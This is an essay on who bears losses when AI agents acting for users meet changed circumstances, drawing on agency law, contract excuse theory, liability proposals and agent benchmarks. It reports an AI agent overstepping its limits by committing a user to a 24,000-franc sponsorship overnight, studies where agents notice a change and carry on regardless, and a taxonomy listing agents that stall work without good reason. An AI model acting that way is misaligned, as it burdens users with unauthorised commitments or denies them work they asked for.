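In all these cases, who pays depends on what the agent was authorised to do. This works because a human agent can pay. With an AI agent, the rule for authorised acts still works, because the principal bears the cost whether or not the agent has any money. The rule for unauthorised acts fails because it assigns the loss to an agent with no assets, so the law needs another way to allocate the loss among the organiser, the provider and the hotel.

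### Why a seller bears more than an agent does

The organiser could instead have bought the rooms from a travel company that promised to supply 40 of them for $12,000. If the company had not yet secured the rooms when the price rose, it would have had to buy them for $16,800 and lose $4,800. A plea of impracticability would probably fail, since courts rarely accept it. The organiser would still bear the risk that it no longer needed the rooms, because it had promised to pay for them. In a sale, each side generally bears the changes that make its own promise harder to keep or less worthwhile, whereas in an agency relationship the principal bears nearly all such changes as long as the agent acts with authority.

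The difference makes sense given what each party earns. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the total price of the rooms will rise by $4,800 before the travel company buys them. The expected loss is $480, which the company can cover by adding $12 to the price of each room. An agent who charges a flat $100 to make the booking has no margin to cover that loss.

The seller also keeps the money if prices fall. An agent can't do this, because the duty of loyalty requires it to act for the principal's benefit. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, someone sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. If the principal gains when prices are lower than expected, it seems reasonable that the principal should also pay when they are higher.

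The first step of the superior risk bearer test is to check whether the contract already assigns the risk. Hiring an agent rather than buying from a seller is evidence that the principal accepted the risk of changes in price and circumstances. If that inference is right, the rest of the test is needed mainly for acts outside the agent's authority or on the edge of it.

The same reasoning suggests that who should bear a price increase depends on what the AI provider has sold. A provider that guarantees 40 rooms at $300 has made a seller's promise and should bear the increase. A provider that charges a flat monthly subscription whatever its agent buys has made no such promise. It collects no premium for the risk that hotel prices will rise and gets no share of the savings when they fall. This argument is based on how the two kinds of contract work, and no court has laid it down as a rule for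 AI agents.

### Whether agency law fits software

The law of agency may not apply to software at all. According to a comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, an AI agent is legally a tool of the person who uses it.

Kolt accepts that this appears to be the consensus but gives two reasons it may not last. The words "at present" in the comment leave room for a different rule as technology advances. The comment also relies on a single article, from 2000, and does not mention earlier work that took the opposite view. Matthew Scherer, one of the scholars Kolt quotes, thinks agency law suits AI because it already deals with agents who use their own judgment and sometimes act against their instructions. Anthony Bellia disagrees, arguing that the relationship between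 a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. A possible compromise is to apply more of agency law as software becomes more autonomous.

This compromise has a serious problem. Simon Chesterman points out that a principal is not liable for acts that go beyond the agent's authority. The more independently the software behaves, the more often its acts will fall outside what the principal authorised. Under agency law, the agent would then be liable, but the software has nothing to pay with. Matthew Oliver adds that principals might have less reason to supervise their agents, because exercising less control would make them less likely to be liable for an agent's wrongs.

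Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems such as agents having information their principals lack, and he argues that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure. He does not propose that courts apply agency law directly.

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, are more sceptical of the comparison. They argue that software cannot consent to a relationship and does not understand penalties as a person does. Developers train some AI systems with numerical scores, but Desai and Riedl think it is probably a mistake to see a negative score as a punishment. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to computer science for ways to do both. They also criticise Kolt for relying on broad values and greater visibility rather than on the institutions that already make online commerce work.

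Neither side would make an AI agent legally responsible. They mostly disagree about whether existing commercial arrangements can handle AI agents' mistakes. Riedl and Desai argue in their earlier paper that these arrangements are fairly robust. An agent cannot spend more than its user's credit limit, and if it buys the wrong item or pays an unacceptable price, the card company can often reverse the payment (a chargeback).

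These protections are more useful for mistakes than for changed circumstances. In the hotel example, the agent books the right number of rooms at the right price and the hotel is ready to provide them, so nothing about the transaction looks wrong to the card company. The organiser could argue that the flood had ended the agent's authority, but the card company would have to settle a question that lawyers would find difficult. Even if it reversed the payment, the loss would move to the hotel, which had done nothing wrong.

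Riedl and Desai discuss one change of circumstances. A newspaper columnist's AI agent had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, and they imagine a user who sends an agent to buy eggs just after a bird flu outbreak has made them scarce. The user probably wants the best price but also wants eggs, so it isn't obvious what the agent should do. Riedl and Desai use the example to show that an agent may exceed its implied authority by accident. If it did, a chargeback would be little help once the user had eaten the eggs.

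The Restatement's description of programs as instruments has a practical advantage in deciding who pays. If the AI agent is the organiser's instrument, its booking is the organiser's booking, and the hotel can rely on it without investigating what the organiser told the software. The organiser can then seek compensation from the provider if it broke its contract or supplied a defective product. Agency law is still a useful guide to what a customer could reasonably expect from a service that acts on their behalf. This combination is an inference from the two positions, and neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl set it out in these terms.

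### Where the losses fall now

Courts have not yet decided a case quite like this one, according to Solicitors Journal, but they have dealt with automated transactions for decades. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court treated a contract made through a ticket machine as one between the customer and the car park operator. In more recent disputes, courts have also looked to the people and companies behind the software.

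The best-known decision about an AI system is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had offered a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline therefore could not leave the customer with a claim against software.

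The tribunal in *Moffatt* protected a customer from a business that used a chatbot. In the hotel example, the organiser uses the AI agent and the hotel is the outsider, so *Moffatt* helps the hotel hold the organiser to the booking. It offers the organiser no obvious help against the provider, though it would help the organiser if the hotel's own chatbot had wrongly promised a refund. The case also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, rather than an instruction that was sensible until something changed.

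Some businesses accept such losses without a legal fight. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose chief executive used AI tools to run its website, write its advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them.

In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software made deals at about 250 times the market price after a failure in one company's systems. To decide whether one side had known about the mistake, the majority of the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. A court taking this approach to the hotel booking would ignore what the agent had read about the flood at 2 a.m., because the programmer had finished work long before. But the software in *Quoine* followed fixed rules and could not have read the news, so a court might well treat a modern AI agent differently.

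It may also be hard to identify the responsible company. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to access a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They promote their own scheme for registering AI agents, so they have a reason to stress the problem. The problem seems minor when an organiser uses an agent through a single travel site with their own card, but it could be much worse if that agent passed the task to several others run by different companies.

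Whether an organiser or a provider bears a loss depends first on their contract. The provider could promise to cover losses from its agent's actions or limit what it owes. Desai and Riedl expect the terms for AI agents to follow those for other software, which disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. That would leave most losses with the customer. If the terms also limited the provider's liability to a year's fees, an organiser paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $4,800.

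A clear term of this kind settles the first step of the superior risk bearer test. It is weaker evidence of who could bear the loss more cheaply, because customers who accept standard terms usually have not negotiated them.

If the contract does not help, the organiser might sue for negligence. Solicitors Journal reports that a Singapore discussion paper in May 2026 and a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce legal statement in July both discussed this possibility. The organiser would generally have to show that the provider owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and foreseeably caused the loss. This may be difficult when nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. In the hotel example, it may be difficult even with a perfect record, because a careful decision can still turn out to be expensive.

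The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was.

The organiser probably can't use the directive to recover a hotel bill. The directive appears to cover only injury, damage to property and the loss of certain data, and the organiser has lost only money. Even if it covered purely financial loss, the organiser would have to show that the agent was defective, and an agent that follows its instructions after a flood, or sensibly waits for more information, may be working as it should.

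Unlike courts, ordinary people sometimes assign fault to the software itself, which could affect who pays. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, participants could divide the fault among the victim, the user, the business that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

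The fault assigned to the AI often moved to the victim or the user rather than to the business that had deployed it. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the relevant responses, depending on how the researchers measured it. The cases concerned accidental harm rather than broken plans, so they are only indirect evidence about hotel bookings. But the organiser in the hotel example is both the user of the AI agent and the one who loses money. If jurors reasoned in the same way, they could shift fault from the agent to the organiser as either the user or the victim, and the provider would owe less. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lima and others in which people held developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected the developers to pay more.

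## Who could have foreseen or prevented the change

Posner and Rosenfield's test first compares the parties' ability to prevent the loss. In the hotel example, neither the organiser nor the provider could have stopped the flood. The venue's owner perhaps could have, but is not a party to their dispute.

However, the organiser loses the $12,000 only if the agent goes on to pay for the rooms. Someone who noticed the flood in time could have prevented the loss, even if they could not have stopped the flood. Prevention can therefore be split into three acts: stopping the event, noticing it, and limiting the loss afterwards. The test is usually stated without separating these acts, but with AI agents they often fall to different parties.

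| Act | Organiser | Provider | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the flood | Could only have chosen another venue | Has no influence | The venue's owner maintains the building |
| Noticing it before paying for the rooms | Knows that the rooms depend on the venue, but is asleep | Supplies the agent that reads the notice at 2 a.m., and knows how often its agents miss such notices | The venue can tell its customers promptly |
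| Limiting the loss | Can decide whether the conference will move | Can build in alerts, or a check before large payments | The hotel can resell the rooms |

To recognise that the change matters, someone has to know both that the venue has flooded and that the rooms are for an event there. At 2 a.m. the agent knows about the flood, while the organiser knows what the rooms are for. In the evening, the organiser could have added a sentence to the instruction explaining their purpose.

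Limiting the loss is mostly up to the organiser, because only the organiser can decide whether to move the conference. Overnight, others can at most keep the organiser's options open.

### How often agents notice a change

A provider can be the cheaper preventer of missed changes only if its agents can learn to catch them. Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether they can. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace in which a record changes after the agent has read it. In one task, the agent used emails, a calendar and a booking portal to find and book a suitable clinic appointment. The portal showed the location of a session, and the experimenters' software later changed that location without announcing it. The agent could return to the original page at any time and had 48 actions to finish the task.

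Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when the page showed a reminder to check the location and a link to the record, and in 15 of 16 when the page also showed the new location.

In a second task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim. The correct amount was the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's current limit, and the limit changed after the agent read it. Opus 5 got all 10 claims right without help. Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, got 1 of 10 right, and 9 of 10 when the approval page displayed the current policy again. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 to 5 with the same change. Gemini's improvement was not statistically significant, and Sonnet's was no longer significant after correcting for all the tests in the paper.

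The same model failed every clinic booking and passed every insurance claim. One possible reason is that the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, whereas the clinic instructions contained no such hint. Kadu and colleagues point out this difference but did not test its effect, and the two tasks differed in other ways. If the wording explains the gap, customers might prevent such failures with very little effort by adding a sentence about what the task depends on.

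Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, ran a larger experiment on agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They took tasks that an agent had already solved, found an assumption behind the solution and secretly broke it. For example, the agent might have saved its work in a folder that the experimenters then made read-only. Every altered task could still be solved. They ran seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, with five attempts at each. Average success fell on all three sets of tasks, from 84.1% to 53.4%, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

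Agents that did well on the original tasks did not always do well on the altered ones. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the change (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse after it (61.9% against 74.7%). A customer who judges an agent by how well it handles ordinary bookings may therefore learn little about how it would handle a flood.

Some agents recognised the change and carried on regardless. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. One caveat is that GPT-5.5 itself did the labelling. When the experimenters described the change in the instruction, the models recovered about 72% of their lost performance on average. The incomplete recovery suggests that even an agent that knows about a change may not act on it well. An agent could likewise learn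 of the flood at 2 a.m. and still book the rooms.

*AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test in which hidden rules can change without notice, also finds that current agents adapt poorly. But agents can overreact to news too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies how delegated tasks go wrong. One category is failing to revise a sound plan when the environment changes, and another is stopping or postponing work without good reason. If a provider made its agents react to every piece of news, they would probably make fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second.

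In the clinic, insurance and command-line experiments, the task was still worth doing after the change; the patient, for example, still needed an appointment. The flood may remove the reason for booking rooms, and these experiments did not test whether agents notice that. It might well be harder to notice, because an agent that books 40 unwanted rooms gets a confirmation instead of the kind of error message it would get if it tried to save a file in a read-only folder.

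Still, the results suggest that providers can get their agents to miss fewer changes. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, and it solved 11.1% of the altered tasks in their test. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, it solved between 27.6% and 29.5%, and did about as well as before on unaltered tasks. Customers can't retrain a model, and a travel site that rents one from another company may not be able to either. But the site can change what its booking pages show the agent, which was enough to change the result in the clinic experiment.

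Such a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it removes. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that the organiser will have to cancel the conference after giving the instruction but before the agent books. If the agent never notices, the expected loss on a $12,000 booking is $24. If the clinic results carried over, a reminder would reduce this to $21, and displaying the latest news about the venue would reduce it to $1.50. A provider that could display the news for 50 cents should do so. On a $90 restaurant booking with the same risk, displaying the news rather than a reminder would save less than 15 cents, so it would not be worth 50 cents. The provider can see the price of each booking, so it can limit its checks to the expensive ones, but it still has to know or guess which news to look for.

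### The case for making developers pay

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that the developer is usually the "least cost avoider" (Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider) of harm from an AI agent. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and it can recover the cost of safety measures through its prices. AI systems are also so complex and opaque that hardly anyone else could find or fix their defects.

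Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give a similar reason for making providers pay. Users may be unable to detect a defect in an agent or, if they do detect one, to change how the agent works. They also give the main reply, which is that providers can't anticipate how their customers will use an agent and don't want to be liable for risks they can't quantify. They propose that the two sides divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable without one.

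These arguments concern harm that an agent causes, so they need adjusting when the loss comes from a flood. The developer of a booking agent is no better placed than anyone else to prevent a venue from flooding. It can only affect the chance that its agent will overlook the flood or respond badly. That is a good reason to make the developer pay when a reasonably designed agent would have avoided the loss. If the agent did everything that a reasonably designed agent could, making the developer pay would need some other justification, because it would not prevent any losses.

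Herbosch makes an exception for users who understand the risk. If a doctor relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate, it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable. He thinks users should be more accountable when they are better able to make an informed decision, so developers should tell them about a system's limitations.

Suppose the provider had told the organiser that its agent misses seven out of eight unannounced changes, roughly the rate in the clinic experiment with the reminder. An organiser who then left the agent to spend $12,000 on non-refundable rooms overnight would have a weak claim. A general warning that AI can make mistakes should count for much less, because it doesn't help the organiser decide which tasks are safe to delegate.

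It will often be unclear whether a better agent would have avoided the loss. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, where courts sometimes award damages for the loss of a chance. If a doctor's negligence deprives a patient of treatment that works only some of the time, the court multiplies the harm by the probability that the negligence caused it. In the hotel case, a negligent provider would owe $7,200 if a properly designed agent would have had a 60% chance of avoiding the $12,000 loss. Experiments like those on the clinic bookings could provide that percentage.

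Herbosch also argues that society should bear some of the risk of AI. Early use of a system improves it for later users, but today's developers cannot charge those users for the benefit, so full liability might discourage developers from releasing useful products. The superior risk bearer test does not account for this benefit because it compares only the parties to a contract.

Users have duties of care too. Gabison and Xian describe two American doctrines under which a principal who chose an agent carelessly or failed to supervise it may have to pay. Both protect third parties, so they would not settle a dispute between an organiser and a provider, but we can still ask how much supervision is worth. Staying up all night to watch the agent would cost the organiser far more than the $24 of expected loss and would defeat the purpose of delegating, whereas telling the agent about the venue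 would take a few seconds.

### Looking at how the user and the agent planned

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that tort law look instead at how the user and the system worked together in each case. If the user controls every step and the AI is merely a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products apply. If the AI pursues aims the user never set, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Most delegated tasks fall between these extremes, because the user sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it. Yao compares such an agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for methods the client didn't choose.

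One of Yao's cases is an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks the developer or supplier may be liable if it let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent sign contracts at its own discretion, he might share the blame.

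To classify a harmful step, Yao would have courts put four questions to the agent's activity log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally binding one, without confirmation?

If the agent books the rooms at 2:10 a.m., the answers to the first three questions are yes. The organiser asked for rooms, booking is the way to get them, and the agent had permission to pay.

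The fourth question is harder. A non-refundable payment of $12,000 is plainly high-risk. Heyneman never mentioned a sponsorship. The organiser named the number of rooms, the price and the night, which looks like confirmation in advance, but did so before the flood.

Yao would also require developers to build in periodic checks that what an agent is doing still fits the user's goals, mostly at foreseeable high-risk moments. A large payment is one such moment. On this reading, a provider would be at fault if its agent knew about the event and spent $12,000 without first looking for news about it.

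Suppose the agent looks for news at 1:55 a.m., finds none and pays, and the venue floods at 2 a.m. The agent did what the organiser wanted, and the provider built a sensible product. Yao would have a court look for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, and here there is none. The loss would stay with the organiser because nobody else did anything wrong, rather than because the organiser could bear the risk more cheaply. Yao accepts that who is responsible and who pays are separate questions, and leaves the second largely to insurance.

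### Dividing responsibility among provider, platform and account holder

Agents often work inside a customer's account on a third party's website. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use an economic model to compare three ways of deciding whether a customer may let an agent operate such an account: the platform decides, the user decides, or agents get protected access if they pass a certification. They favour certification and suggest how to divide responsibility when something goes wrong.

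The agent's provider would be responsible if the agent exceeded its authority, leaked private data or failed to keep logs. The platform would be responsible for careless security and for shutting out certified agents without good reason. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding warnings. Anyone who certified the agent would be responsible for a grossly negligent review.

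Every entry on the list is some kind of misconduct, so the list doesn't allocate a loss that happens without misconduct. In the flood case, the agent stays within its authority, the platform processes a valid booking and the account holder gives an honest instruction.

The principle behind the list is more helpful. Zhang and Xu would place responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Monitoring could include noticing a flood, so the provider of an agent that works through the night seems a good candidate for responsibility. But Zhang and Xu suggest this principle alongside their model rather than derive it from the model, and they acknowledge that the model does not produce a unique liability rule.

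Unlike all three proposals, the superior risk bearer test lets a court assign a loss to a party who did nothing wrong. If neither the organiser nor the provider could reasonably have avoided the cost of the flood, the court then considers insurance.

### When the parties know different things

The test is easiest to apply when one party held nearly all the relevant information. In the early 1970s, Westinghouse agreed to supply electric utilities with uranium for years ahead, largely at fixed prices. It had not yet bought most of the uranium it promised. The market price then rose several times over, and in 1975 Westinghouse announced it would not deliver the uranium, claiming commercial impracticability. The economist Paul Joskow studied the affair in 1977.

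Westinghouse could not have stopped the price from rising. But it knew how much uranium it had promised to all its customers and how much it had secured, while each utility could see only its own contract. It could have limited the loss by buying uranium earlier or promising less. Under the superior risk bearer test, that is a strong reason to refuse to excuse Westinghouse. The official comments on the American sales statute also support refusal. Camero notes that one of them treats a rise in the market price as the sort of risk that fixed-price contracts are meant to cover.

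An AI provider resembles Westinghouse in that it can see what no single customer can, namely how many bookings its agents make each night and how often they miss a change. But the provider doesn't know what each booking is for, while Westinghouse knew everything it needed to measure its own exposure.

Camero objects that the test's factors can point to different parties, as they did with the printing machine. In the hotel example, the provider knows how reliable its agents are, but only the organiser knows what is at stake.

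It also matters which party could have shared its information more easily. The organiser could have told the agent about the venue in one sentence. The provider could have told the organiser how often its agents miss changes, but this would not have helped the organiser notice the flood while asleep.

This suggests a rule for losses that a well-designed agent could have avoided if it had known about the venue. The provider should pay if the organiser mentioned the venue, or if it was obvious from emails that the agent had to read for the task. The organiser should pay if they never mentioned it and the agent had no reasonable way to work it out. This rule is inferred from the test and is not settled law.

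The suggested rule gives both parties a reason to be careful, because a careful party can avoid paying for the other's mistakes. If the provider always paid, organisers would have less reason to explain what their bookings depend on, and if the organiser always paid, the provider would have less reason to improve its agents.

The hardest cases will be about what the agent should have inferred. Someone who books 40 rooms for the same night is probably holding an event, and language models are good at guessing what people leave unsaid. As they improve, the customer's failure to mention something should become a weaker defence.

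### Hindsight and activity logs

A court asks who could have foreseen or prevented a loss only after the loss has happened. Knowing that it happened makes it seem more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Camero draws on experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. Fischhoff gave one group of people a short description of a historical event and four possible outcomes. A second group received the same material but was also told which outcome had occurred, and it consistently gave that outcome a higher probability than the first group did. In other experiments, people remembered giving higher probabilities to events that later happened than they really had, and they were unaware that their memories had shifted.

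Courts may have made this mistake after the oil crisis of the 1970s, when oil-exporting countries imposed an embargo and then raised the price of crude oil by 400% in four months. According to Camero, courts found the crisis foreseeable, because governments had so often interfered with the oil trade, and refused to excuse companies hurt by the shortage. But if the crisis had been easy to foresee, more of those companies would presumably have protected themselves against it.

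People also tend to underestimate the chance that bad events will happen to them. Camero sees this as another reason why contracts leave out known risks. An organiser may know that venues sometimes flood and still not think of it when booking rooms.

Camero argues that the superior risk bearer test has the same weakness as the foreseeability rule it might replace, because the judge deciding who could have reduced the risk has more information than either party had at the time. This problem seems most serious when the judge must decide whether the agent should have noticed a warning. An overnight agent may read hundreds of messages and web pages. Once the conference has collapsed, the flood notice stands out, and a judge can easily forget that it was only one of them.

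Activity logs can help with part of this problem. A log with reliable times can show that the agent opened the notice at 2 a.m. and paid for the rooms at 2:10, so nobody has to rely on memory, the source of some of the bias in Fischhoff's experiments. But a judge who reads the log still knows the outcome, like the second group in his other experiment.

Kadu and colleagues logged separately whether their software had sent a page and whether the agent had received it, but they stress that neither record proves that the agent understood the page. Logs can also be wrong. When the researchers tested their checking system on 39 deliberately corrupted records from an outside generator, it caught 25, while simple log checks caught 4.

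The provider usually controls the log as well, and it is the most likely defendant, so Yao would let courts draw inferences against the party that kept missing or selective records, or require that party to prove its case. An agent's log also contains little about what the organiser knew that evening. If the venue had emailed a warning about its drains the week before and the agent had no access to the inbox, the warning would not appear in the log.

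Two further steps could reduce the bias, though neither comes from these sources. A court could give the log up to 2:10 a.m. to reviewers who don't know what happened next and ask them what a sensible agent should have done. This would put them in the position of Fischhoff's first group. The court could also order the provider to run the same agent many times on the same messages and count how often it connects the flood with the rooms. If the agent usually made the connection, the failure that night was bad luck or a rare fault. If it almost never did, the court would still have to decide whether the provider, given what it knew before the flood, could have fixed the problem at a reasonable cost.

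## Who can insure against the loss or absorb it

If the agent checks for news, finds none and pays $12,000 for the rooms ten minutes before the venue floods, neither the organiser nor the provider is at fault. Under the superior risk bearer test, the only remaining question is which of them could have insured against the loss more cheaply.

That depends partly on how much the organiser dislikes the risk. With the same 1 in 500 chance as before, the expected loss is $24. Economists often assume that losing a given fraction of your wealth hurts equally whether you are rich or poor. On that assumption, an organiser with $60,000 would pay about $27 to avoid the risk, only $3 more than the expected loss. An organiser with $15,000, whom the loss would nearly ruin, would pay about $48.

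A provider worth billions can treat the risk as a $24 cost, but it also has to appraise the conference and handle any claim. If that costs $10, the provider's total is $34, so moving the risk to the provider would waste $7 in the first case and save $14 in the second. For most customers and most bookings, the insurance part of the test involves small sums. It matters when the loss is large compared with what the customer owns.

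### Excuse as a kind of insurance

Excuse works like insurance for the promisor, who pays for it by accepting a lower price and collects by not having to pay damages. Alan Sykes published a model in 1990 to test whether this is good insurance, and Lando sets out a simplified version in *When should contract obligations be relieved under changed circumstances?*

A seller promises to make something worth V to the buyer for a fixed price r. When they sign, both parties know the probability of each possible production cost c, but not what the cost will be. If c exceeds a threshold B, the court discharges the contract and the seller owes nothing. Otherwise, the seller must perform or pay expectation damages of V − r, which is what the buyer would have gained from performance.

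If the court never discharges the contract, the seller compares the loss from performing, c − r, with the damages, V − r. Performing is cheaper whenever c is less than V, so the seller makes the goods exactly when they are worth more than they cost. The buyer gains V − r whether the seller performs or pays damages, so the seller bears all the risk.

Discharge never helps a risk-neutral seller. If B is at or above V, discharge applies only when the seller would have paid damages instead of performing. The seller saves the damages, but the buyer now risks getting nothing and will want a price cut worth at least as much, on average, as the damages saved. If B is below V, the seller will sometimes decline to make goods that are worth more than they cost, which leaves less for the two of them to share.

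Sykes found that discharge may not help a risk-averse seller. For example, suppose V is 100, and c is 40 with probability 80%, 98 with probability 10% and 150 with probability 10%. The table shows the seller's profit under three rules, with the price under each set so that the buyer expects to gain 40.

| Cost | Chance | No discharge, price 60 | Discharge at 150 only, price 55.56 | Discharge at 98 and 150, price 50 |
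|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 20 | 15.56 | 10 |
| 98 | 10% | −38 | −42.44 | 0 |
| 150 | 10% | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

If the court never discharges the contract, the buyer gains 40 whatever happens. If the court discharges it when the cost is 150, the buyer gets nothing one time in ten and has to gain 44.44 the rest of the time to average 40, so the price falls from 60 to 55.56.

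With discharge, the seller loses money one time in ten instead of two in ten, but the loss is bigger because the seller must still perform at a cost of 98 and receives less for it. A seller with reserves of 41 would survive every outcome without discharge but would have a 10% chance of bankruptcy with it. But discharge also reduces the standard deviation of profit (a measure of how much it typically varies) from 23.6 to 17.5. A seller who only wanted steadier profits would therefore prefer discharge, and Lando notes that Sykes accepted this exception.

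The last column shows the results under a more lenient court. The price falls to 50 and the seller never loses money. This costs the seller only 0.2 on average, because one time in ten, goods worth 2 more than they cost go unmade. Most risk-averse sellers would probably take that deal. So excuse can be good or bad insurance for the same seller, depending on where the court sets the threshold, and Sykes doubted that courts know enough to set it correctly.

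### When releasing the promisor spreads risk better

Lando thinks Sykes was too pessimistic. The problem in the table disappears if there are only two possible costs, one low and one high. Suppose the cost is 40 with probability 90% and 150 with probability 10%. Without discharge, the seller gets 20 if the cost is low and −40 if it is high. With discharge, the seller gets 15.56 or 0. The average is 14 either way, but discharge removes the only loss. Some real disputes are close to this, such as those over a concert hall, which usually either stands or burns down.

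Discharge also looks better if the event destroys something the seller has already paid for. In one of Lando's examples, a seller invests 1 to be able to make goods for 3 and sell them for 5 to a buyer who values them at 7. A pandemic then makes production impossible. If the seller owes damages, it loses its investment of 1 and pays the buyer 2, which leaves the buyer as well off as if there had been no pandemic. If the court discharges the contract, the seller loses 1 and the buyer gets nothing. If the seller is risk-averse and the buyer is not, discharge probably shares the risk better. Sykes conceded a similar point about sellers who lose uninsured equipment or buildings.

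The third reservation is that Sykes held V fixed. In his model damages can never exceed V − r, but in practice the value of goods often rises along with their cost. For instance, the travel company that sold the organiser 40 rooms at a fixed price would owe about $4,800 if it failed to supply them at 6 a.m., and more if prices kept rising, so discharge would spare the company its largest losses.

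Excusing the company would also take away the price protection the organiser had bought. Johnston (2025), in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, argues that the main benefit of agreeing a price in advance is protection from later market prices. If courts excuse sellers whenever the market moves far enough, the buyer is left with something close to a promise to buy at the later market price. This seems a strong reason not to excuse a company that sold rooms at a guaranteed price.

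Lando mainly considers cases with little moral hazard. In these cases, the promisor could not reasonably have written a clause for the event, prevented it or limited the damage, so releasing them would not make them careless. A flood ten minutes after a sensible booking fits this description, but not if the agent overlooked a flood notice.

Lando thinks courts should consider the cost of disputes even when there is no moral hazard. Suppose courts excuse sellers whose costs have doubled, but nobody is sure where the line is, so parties argue over any increase between 80% and 120%. If courts lower the line to an 80% increase, parties will start to argue over increases between 60% and 80%, and stop arguing over those between 100% and 120%. Smaller increases are usually more common, so the number of disputes goes up. This favours keeping relief for severe shocks, and perhaps for long contracts,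 in which severe shocks are less rare. Relief is a bad fit for a hotel booking because the legal fees in a dispute could easily exceed $12,000.

### When many tasks fail together

A provider that promised to cover its customers' losses would rely on pooling. Suppose its agents handle 10,000 tasks a year, each with a 1% chance of losing the customer $12,000. The expected loss is $1.2 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $119,000. Charging $150 a task would bring in $1.5 million, enough to cover the losses in about 99 years out of 100.

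Now suppose that one shared error causes all the losses. Each task still has a 1% chance of failing, and the expected loss is still $1.2 million. But in 99 years out of 100 the provider pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $120 million. At $1.5 million a year, it would need 80 years to save that much.

An organiser who bears their own loss has a 1% chance of losing $12,000 in either situation. Correlation hurts only whoever has taken on everyone's risk, so it removes the provider's main advantage over the organiser as an insurer.

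Real losses are likely to be partly independent and partly correlated across tasks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) models this with a probability q that a common shock, such as a bad model update, changes the expected loss on every task. The expected loss per task is S if there is a shock and I if there isn't. As the number of tasks grows, the variance of the average loss approaches q(1 − q)(S − I)² rather than zero.

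Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shock that makes half of all tasks fail. Then S is $6,000, while I is still $120. This risk adds only about $6 to the expected loss per task, but the standard deviation of the average loss cannot fall below about $186 per task, however many customers the provider has. Without the risk of a shock, the standard deviation would be about $12 with 10,000 tasks and $1.20 with a million.

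Losses can be independent even when all the agents run on the same model. Copies of a model probably share blind spots, as the clinic bookings suggest. But even if every agent misses every flood notice, floods in different cities still happen independently, so the provider can pool the losses, although it will have more of them to pay for. Losses are correlated if many customers depend on the same event, such as a pandemic that cancels every conference, or if an error needs no outside event to trigger it, as when an update makes every agent book the wrong date.

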